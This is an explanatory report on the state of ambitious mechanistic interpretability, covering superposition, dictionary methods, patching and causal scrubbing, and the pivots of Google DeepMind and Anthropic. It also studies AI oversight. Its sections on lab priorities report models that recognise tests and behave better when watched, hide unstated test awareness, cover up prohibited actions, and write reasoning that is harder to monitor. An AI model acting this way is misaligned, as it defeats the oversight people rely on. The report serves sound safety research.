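# Has ambitious circuit-level interpretability gained traction on frontier language models?

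## What a circuit explanation of a language model is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how the inside of a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose the network's overall layout, but training produces the procedure it follows by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. The resulting weights come without any explanation of what they do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Ambitious interpretability, the most demanding form of the field, aims for a complete or nearly complete account of a network's mechanisms.

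The programme began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced small groups of connected neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed that with enough patience a whole network might be explained the same way. The 2021 framework, from the AI company Anthropic, applied the approach to language models, starting with toy versions of at most two layers when GPT-3 already had 96. Researchers now disagree about whether the approach has made real progress on the most capable language models, partly because they have different kinds of explanation in mind.

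### How a transformer produces a prediction

The language models in this report are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each token's position the residual stream. It carries the results of earlier layers to later ones and does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

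Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate in the stack. An attention layer contains multiple heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at a later one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of those numbers, responds if the sum is high enough, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the response. The responses of all these parts to a given input are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

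Given the text "The capital of France is", a language model predicts the next word at the position of "is". An MLP layer at that position can read only the residual stream there, so an attention head must first move information from the position of "France".

### Neurons, features and superposition

The 2021 framework left MLP layers out of most of its analysis because they had proved much harder to understand. Much of the difficulty came from their neurons. Neurons would be convenient units of explanation if each responded to one recognisable thing, and some in InceptionV1 do. One detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah's group found no subtle property that these share. The problem seemed worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues,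 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Such neurons are called polysemantic. They make it hard to trace anything through a network because, as Olah and colleagues point out, when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

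The car detector also gave the first hint of a cause. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. This uses one fewer neuron, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear in the same picture. Olah's group called this superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the observation into a general hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly,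 they interfere, so when one feature is active, others look faintly active too. Interference stays low if every feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because features that would interfere seldom appear together.

To show that this can happen, the same group trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The group cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

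Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken's group considered a single on-off neuron and four features, only one present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction error (log loss) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

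"Feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third and advised against settling on a definition early. In practice, most researchers use the word for a unit of a model's internal activity that corresponds to something a person can describe, such as mentions of France.

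If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions, and the standard method is to learn a dictionary of them. A dictionary is a long list of directions, chosen so that adding up just a few entries comes close to reproducing the model's activations on any given input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from the dictionary. Bricken's group, for example, rewrote the activity of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 features. The reconstruction error is the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

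A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, rather than to reproduce a layer's activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders because an autoencoder's features are usually combinations of very many neurons, so tracing one feature through an MLP layer means tracking all those neurons at once. A cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of later MLP layers (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Researchers have since questioned how much these substitutes for neurons are needed, and the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

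### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a set of model parts, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. The windows, wheels and car detector form a small circuit. In a language model, the parts can be attention heads, single neurons or dictionary features, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. Researchers claim that the parts cause the behaviour, and they test this by interfering with the model while it runs. They do not usually claim that the circuit is the smallest set of parts that could produce the behaviour.

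Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher suspects that one attention head, H, copies the identity of the country from the position of "France" to the position of "is", where later layers turn it into the name of a city. The crudest test is ablation, which means switching H off. The researcher can set H's output to zero or, somewhat better, replace it with H's average output over many texts, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the probability of "Paris" then collapses, H evidently matters for this prompt, but the researcher still doesn't know why. H may have carried the identity of the country, but it may just as well have carried the information that the sentence is in English, or that a place name should come next.

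Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves H's output, then runs the France prompt again and replaces H's output with the saved one, changing nothing else. If the answer changes to "Rome", H carries information about which country the prompt names. The language, the grammar and the word "capital" were the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the result depends heavily on the choice of the second prompt. An Italian translation of the sentence would pick out parts that track the language, while "The currency of France is" would pick out parts that track which fact the sentence asks for. Patching cannot detect a part that responds in the same way to both prompts, however much the model depends on it.

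The researcher can also patch in the other direction, placing H's output from the France prompt into the Italy run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends measuring the effect by the gap between the raw scores of the two answers. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 6 points on the France prompt, trails it by 4 on the Italy prompt, and leads it by 1 after the patch, then the patch has recovered 5 of the 10 points. H carries about half of the effect on this measure, and the researcher has to look for the rest in other parts of the model.

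Putting Italy's activity into the France run tests whether H is necessary for the answer, and putting France's activity into the Italy run tests whether H is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the country independently, disturbing one changes nothing, but restoring one is enough to bring "Paris" back. If the model needs both heads at once, disturbing either ruins the answer, and restoring either alone has no effect. Real models also have backup heads, which do little in normal operation but take over when a researcher disables the main head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70 per cent of what was lost, so the ablation would have shown only about 30 per cent of the missing part's contribution.

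### From one feature to a whole model

Strictly speaking, patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt the researcher tried. People still say they "understand" a model after achieving any of several things, some far harder than others.

Finding a feature is the most modest result. A researcher identifies internal activity that tracks something describable, such as a direction that becomes active whenever a text mentions France. This does not show that the model uses that direction to name capitals, for example. The finding can also be wrong. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with an image model in which one layer may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dog heads. A simple classifier trained on that layer will still predict dog heads accurately, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head detector.

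Explaining one output means tracing which parts of the model led to "Paris" on this particular prompt, and how. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) work at this level in *Circuit Tracing*, drawing graphs of the steps a model takes on prompts they selected.

Explaining a behaviour over many inputs requires much more. The account of H would have to cover Kenya and Peru, as well as the phrasing "France's capital city is", and it should also predict when the model will get a capital wrong. As Dunefsky's group show, patching on one input may reveal that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active in some sentences where the later one is not. Transcoders help because they split the direct influence of one feature on another into two factors: how active the earlier feature is on the current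 input, and a connection strength that depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every input.

Ambitious interpretability aims to explain a whole model, which means doing this for everything the model does and leaving nothing unexplained that could hide something important. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a field that strives to specify a network's computations comprehensively. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, says the aim is "to fully understand how neural networks work", but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. Olah's group wrote in 2020 that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a model's overall behaviour, and hoped that with enough effort the larger statements could be broken down into smaller ones.

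Researchers want such a complete explanation mostly for safety. A claim such as "this model will never lie" covers every possible input, including inputs unlike any that the model's developers have tried, so explaining any number of examples cannot establish it. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might, because researchers could then go through the list, though he thought there was a significant chance that this would not work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) calls this idea enumerative safety and describes it as an ambitious dream, in which a full inventory of a model's features would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

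## Who says the ambitious programme has stalled, and who disagrees

The strong form of the sceptics' claim is that no approach to explaining a network completely has gained traction on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Traction here means measurable progress towards the approach's own goal. The claim is about results so far, so someone can accept it and still expect the programme to succeed later.

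Few researchers say outright that the ambitious programme has stalled. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, comes closest. In 2025 he and Laura Hiscott argued that a large model's behaviour is probably too complex to compress into an explanation a person could grasp, which would also rule out later success. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the ambitious goal in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A commenter on the post, apparently Hendrycks, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

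Other doubts are narrower. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, said Nanda thinks the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, doubt the evidence instead. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons it made. Méloux's group argue that interpretability has the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders, and even causal tests,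 can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. If so, some reported successes may be illusions. The group propose testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, which they expect to make the field more rigorous.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In their post of 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that over the previous year their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to pragmatic interpretability. This approach uses whatever partial understanding of a model helps with a chosen safety task. They made the change partly because they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They now measure their research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

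Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user, then took the difference to get a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this single pair of prompts. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said with an expletive that the pursuit of near-complete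 understanding had been useless here.

The example supports the view that partial understanding is sometimes enough, though it provides little evidence about whether complete understanding is possible. It also shows why someone might want more than partial understanding. The team acknowledged in a footnote that the subtracted direction could contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering would have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They did not think this had happened, but to settle the question, a researcher has to know more about the direction than how subtracting it changes the score.

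The team drew its other main lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It spent the first six months trying to lower reconstruction error and learned little about whether the technique was useful. It learned more from testing autoencoders on proxy tasks. Autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

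On the field's record as a whole, Google DeepMind's team was more generous than talk of a retreat might suggest. It saw "genuine partial progress". Researchers had discovered that models plan ahead and represent whether they recognise a person or place, had worked out what some models learned in fine-tuning, and had shed light on why real models deceive or resist being shut down. The team put these successes down to an understanding that was useful but highly incomplete. Near-complete reverse-engineering, it wrote, still felt "far out of reach", and it named these obstacles:

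- Superposition, especially where features spread across several layers.
- The growing dependence of models on random sampling, long exchanges and the use of outside tools, which makes the algorithm that researchers have to explain much more complex.
- Reconstruction error in learned dictionaries, which is significant and shows no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders pick up new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error.
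- Self-repair, the work of backup heads and similar parts, which keeps interventions from giving clean results.
- The cost of models designed to be interpretable from the start, which shows no sign of falling far enough for frontier use.

The authors also guessed at why the record is mixed. Networks seem to have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The authors thought the successes came from the legible part and that researchers had made little progress on the rest. They added that their change of direction did not depend on this guess.

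They wrote that they "can't rule out" ambitious work succeeding with more time and investment, and described complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. They did not say that this work should stop, but they advised the next researcher deciding what to work on to choose a pragmatic project, which they thought would do more good.

### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published his personal view, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days later. As evidence of progress, he says that circuits have become simpler while the tests have become stricter. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model chooses which of two names should complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. By late 2025, Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity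 with about half a dozen channels and neurons, in models it had trained to have mostly zero weights.

The usual method replaces the activity of each part outside the circuit with its average over prompts for the task. Those averages still reflect what the prompts have in common, such as each containing two names, so supposedly irrelevant parts may still contribute to the result. In the stricter test, Gao's group used averages over the model's whole training text, which removes most of that contribution.

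Gao concedes that the strictest measures he and others can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to track progress with weaker measures. His comparison is also between specially trained models and an ordinary one, although he guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. Taken at face value, his evidence shows traction on small models.

Gao's route to frontier models depends on what researchers might learn from small ones. If they had a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, they could look for recurring patterns in it, use them to make their methods more efficient, and so learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, even a method that can never scale could be an essential step. This is a reasonable research strategy, but Gao gives no example of a small interpretable model that has made a larger one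 easier to explain, and he allows that full understanding may be impossible.

Gao thinks the potential benefit justifies the risk. He compares interpretability to debugging software, where a programmer who only prints out occasional values gets a sketchy and often misleading picture of a bug, while one who opens a debugger immediately sees several wrong assumptions. He also argues that future systems will differ from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to survive the change, or at least to give warning before it fails, if its designers know why it works. A commenter added that pragmatic methods are inherently limited, because a company that acts on a warning signal creates pressure for its models to evade that signal. The commenter also proposed that "promising" should mean able to lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, Gao's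 optimism and Nanda's disappointment could both be justified.

Another commenter criticised the goal itself. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about an AI system without handing the question to another system, the commenter argued, then no one can achieve it, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Letting the person take as long as necessary over each question and look up only what is relevant does not solve the problem, because they must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which means considering all the detail again. In the commenter's view, the remaining option was to accept answers that are well supported but not guaranteed. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this option, but thought that self-repair made it hard in practice, and asked why anyone should still call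 it ambitious.

The objection is strongest against the guarantees that first made complete explanation attractive, such as a promise that a model will never lie. It is much weaker against the research itself, since explanations can become more complete and more reliable without ever being finished. The commenter accepted this, liked most of the current projects, and wanted them to continue.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered Nanda on different grounds. Bau runs an academic interpretability laboratory and sorts its research into three kinds: detecting deception in models, helping people learn from what models know, and asking what thinking is. He regards the second as the most important but chose to defend the third, using a story about glass. Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had a practical trade in spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into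 lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal distant ships hours before the naked eye could see them. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found evidence that the Earth is one planet among several.

Google DeepMind's team had already partly granted the point. Its members disagreed about how much undirected science the field needs, but agreed that some researchers should do it. Bau's story helps less on the question of traction. Galileo had a working instrument before he looked at Jupiter, having raised the telescope's magnification from three times to twenty, and sceptics doubt whether ambitious interpretability has one.

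In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered sceptics of interpretability as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He disputes the claim that nobody can understand large networks in any meaningful sense. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Researchers can indeed rerun a network exactly and alter any part of it, which no biologist can do with an animal. But people designed only the architecture and the training process, and easy experiments do not guarantee a short explanation.

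He answers the claim that interpretability never improves anything with cases where it did. For example, researchers discovered induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This discovery led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Such cases show that understanding one mechanism can be useful, which Google DeepMind's team also believes.

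Potts concedes most on safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. The Sonnet 4.5 audit arguably supplied one later that year, but it used simple steering.

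### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic had been the most prominent organisation pursuing the ambitious programme. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial change in the team's work over the preceding year. The team had mainly pursued ambitious interpretability as a long-term programme. It now concentrates on work it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

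Most of the reasons concern urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Companies have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read a model's activations directly could make up for this loss of information.

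Lindsey also explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools on its production models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What the laboratories' decisions are evidence of

Sceptics can therefore point out that two of the leading teams have moved away from the programme, even though they had direct access to frontier models and strong reasons to want it to succeed. This is strong evidence that the programme has stalled only if the teams would have stayed had it been making steady progress.

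Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams both judge complete reverse-engineering partly by whether it could succeed before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a team gives it a 5 per cent chance of success within five years and a 40 per cent chance within twenty. The programme may be the team's best project if it expects dangerous AI in twenty years, but it looks poor if the team shortens that forecast to five, even though the method has not changed. Google DeepMind's team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, in case artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives that soon. Anthropic's window is 6 to 18 months, and a large scientific programme could be advancing well and still not fit into it. Short timelines are not the only reason, though. Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they would want quick feedback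 from experiments even if AGI were twenty years away.

Better alternatives, such as natural language autoencoders, can also draw a team away from circuit research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Auditors can use this kind of tool to see what an activation appears to contain, but not how the weights produced it. Its success makes circuit research less attractive by comparison, but does not make circuits harder to find. Google DeepMind's team likewise wrote that the strongest argument for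 its new approach was that it seemed to be working.

Setting these motives aside leaves the teams' own testimony about how difficult the work is: Google DeepMind's disappointment and list of obstacles, and Anthropic's admission. This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who tried. But a goal that is "far out of reach" can still be getting closer, so the testimony is strong evidence against success within a few years and much weaker evidence against any progress at all.

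The two decisions are not independent, either. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post, which took its main example from his team's work. According to that post, his group of five was already studying whatever made it curious, with whatever tools worked, and turning the results into practical tests afterwards. Anthropic's update extends an approach that some of its researchers had adopted by 2025, so it is weaker confirmation than if a second team had reached the same verdict independently.

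Other companies' choices suggest that the programme has not stalled. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Neither Altman's interest nor the two teams' departures is strong evidence on whether Cammarata is right about neurons.

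## What would count as traction

The laboratories' decisions are only indirect evidence about the ambitious programme. Direct evidence comes from measuring how accurate its explanations are, how much of a model they cover, and how much labour and computing they take to produce. Each measurement gives a level and, if repeated over several years, a rate of improvement, so a method can score low and still be improving. The claim that no approach has gained traction is about the rate, but much of the evidence for it, such as a large reconstruction error, shows only the level.

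The rate of progress is harder to measure because new models keep replacing those at the frontier. Suppose a method explained 10 per cent of the behaviour of the best model of 2024. Two years later, it explains 20 per cent of that model's behaviour, but only 5 per cent of the behaviour of the best model of 2026. The method has improved, but it explains less of the frontier model's behaviour than it did in 2024. Evidence of traction on frontier models therefore has to come from models that were near the frontier when researchers studied them, or from results that hold up as models grow.

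### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Researchers test this by intervening in the model, such as by ablation or patching. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, presented a strict and systematic version of these tests. The researcher first writes down which parts of the network compute what, then replaces every activation that could be replaced without hurting the model's performance if that account were true.

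Take a small network that receives three numbers and has to answer whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C all feed part D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks, and C does nothing that matters. The test then runs as follows:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 1, 7). The right answer is yes.
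2. Start at the output. If D carries only a yes or a no, its activity on any other input with the answer yes should serve equally well. Draw such an input, say (2, 8, 0).
3. Go back to the parts that feed D. On (2, 8, 0), the first number fails the check and the second passes. Take A's activity from a random input whose first number also fails, such as (1, 9, 4), and B's from a random input whose second number also passes, such as (6, 4, 2). Take C's from any input at all.
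4. Go back once more. If A looks only at the first number, it needs only the 1 from (1, 9, 4), so replace the 9 and the 4 with numbers from another random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping only its second number.
5. Run the network with all these replacements in place and mark its answer against the reference input. Repeat this for many reference inputs, and compare the average with the intact network's.

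If the hypothesis is right, the patched-together network still outputs yes. If A also responds to the third number, or D uses information from C, the replacements scramble that information and performance falls.

Redwood Research scored hypotheses on a scale where 100 per cent is the intact network's performance and 0 per cent is its performance against randomly shuffled labels. For a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance, a hypothesis that named three important attention heads and specified how two of them get their information scored 88 per cent. When the group also specified how the third head works, the score fell to 72 per cent, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and has more chances to be wrong. The simple account of induction heads scored only 35 per cent in a two-layer model. The group raised this to 86 per cent by revising the account so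 that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information through extra pathways.

A high causal scrubbing score does not prove a hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. It can also miss parts of the model that suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it would fail, because on inputs where the rule works, those parts only hurt the model's performance.

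It is also unclear what score would be good enough. A few months after publication, one author said their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. This author would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically correct if it scored about 95 per cent. The lower scores could mean that an explanation lacked minor details, or that it was too incomplete to be useful for safety.

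### Which average to use

Causal scrubbing is laborious and most explanations do poorly on it, so researchers often settle for mean ablation, in which they freeze everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The result depends on which texts go into the average. Suppose the model completing "The capital of France is" has a part J that activates whenever a city name should come next. J's activity is 10 on every prompt in the task, because every prompt asks for a capital, but it averages 0.1 over all the model's training text.

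If a researcher freezes J at 10, its average for the task, later layers still receive the information that a city should follow. The circuit can therefore produce "Paris" without including J, even though the model needs J. Freezing J at 0.1, its average over all training text, removes that information, so the circuit fails until the researcher adds J.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this stricter average in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They preferred it to activation patching, which also misses whatever the prompts share. In one of their tasks, a model has to track whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

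Even replacing parts with the stricter average is a less demanding test than causal scrubbing. A part frozen at its average carries no information about any particular text, whereas a part given its activity from a random text may carry specific but wrong information. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that circuits held up much less well under random replacements, even when these affected only the parts outside the circuit. Redwood Research also objects that an average may be a value the part never takes in normal operation, with unpredictable effects on everything downstream. Gao's group answers that such values should hurt performance much more often than they help. The group also ablates only the circuit, to confirm that performance collapses.

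Tests of faithfulness thus vary greatly in strictness, and Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he therefore counts it as progress when researchers get good results on harder tests than before. He admits that this creates poor incentives, since a researcher who adopts a harder test may find a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. Techniques can improve steadily while still scoring zero on the strictest tests, but as long as they do, nobody can say how much more they need to improve.

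### How much of the model an explanation accounts for

Completeness is the share of a behaviour that an explanation accounts for, while coverage is the share of a model's inputs and behaviours that have any explanation. A circuit that fully explained how a model names capital cities would be complete but would add almost nothing to coverage if the model also writes software and translates Finnish. Coverage is hard to state exactly because nobody has a list of everything a large model does, but researchers can estimate it by drawing prompts at random from ordinary use and counting how many their method explains. Success on prompts chosen because the method worked on them is weak evidence of coverage.

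Coverage depends heavily on how much work each explanation takes. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and those circuits handled simple tasks in small models. At that rate, explaining a million behaviours would take a million researcher-days, even if the circuits in a frontier model were no more complicated. To reach frontier models, a method must either keep the work per explanation low as models grow or reduce it through automation.

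With learned dictionaries, researchers can measure completeness over all kinds of text at once. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction in place of the original activations, and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

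L_original is the intact model's average prediction error, L_dictionary is its error when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and L_ablated is its error when the researcher sets those activations to zero instead. If these were 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, loss recovered would be 1 − (2.5 − 2.0)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95 per cent.

That is weak evidence of a nearly complete account, because setting the whole residual stream to zero partway through a model destroys the model, and almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. It is more informative to compare the model with the dictionary inserted to an ordinary model that has the same loss. Loss falls more and more slowly as developers use more computing power for training, so the last half-point of improvement takes far more computing power than an earlier one.

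Suppose that loss cannot go below 1.5, and that the gap above 1.5 halves each time training compute rises a hundredfold. The intact model has a gap of 0.5. Inserting the dictionary raises the gap to 1.0, the same as for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute. A dictionary that recovers 95 per cent of the loss is therefore equivalent to a 99 per cent cut in the model's training compute. Under the same rule, reducing loss from 5.0 to 4.5 would take less than three times as much compute. Researchers have applied this kind of conversion to real dictionaries, including OpenAI's for GPT-4.

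A dictionary that captures only a small share of a large model's features may raise the loss by only a fraction of a point. Many tokens are easy to predict, so the model could lose most of its mechanisms and still get those tokens right. Tracing a circuit also usually requires dictionaries at several layers, which can degrade the model further.

Compute-equivalent loss has drawbacks of its own. To calculate it, a researcher needs to know how loss varies with compute for comparable models, and the right curve is hard to find. A good result also doesn't show that anyone can understand the dictionary. For example, the model's own neurons reproduce its activations perfectly, but researchers found them too confusing.

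An explanation also has to be simple enough for a person to follow. Researchers usually measure simplicity by counting the parts and connections in a circuit, though some use the length of a proof about the model's performance. Some published circuits could be smaller. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removed 20 per cent of the connections from two known circuits, with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model.

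### Explanations that pass by accident

A good score means little if an untrained network can match it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If k of 100 random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then (k + 1)/101 estimates how often random computation would do that well. Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 5 per cent, provided none of them scores as well as the trained network.

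The group tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes distinguished favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the vectors for individual words and remained after passing through random layers. Measuring what training added therefore requires comparing the trained network's score with the random one's, because a comparison with chance also counts information that was available without that training.

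These experiments cover only probes. For sparse autoencoders, Méloux and colleagues cite another group's study of random networks, and for circuits they cite their own earlier work. Such findings show that a plausible-looking feature is weak evidence by itself, but not that the same methods fail on trained networks.

Many incompatible explanations can also pass the same test on a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a very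 simple function. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and more than one explanation remained even after they chose the simplest.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from such toy models. When they trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, so a model that performs many tasks may be less ambiguous. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show that it does.

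Part of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons* describes a network in which two parts, P and Q, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone reproduces the right outputs, so a researcher who prefers the smallest circuit will wrongly conclude that the network uses only one. Forcing Q to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which couldn't happen if P were the whole circuit. The same intervention on P rules out Q alone. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

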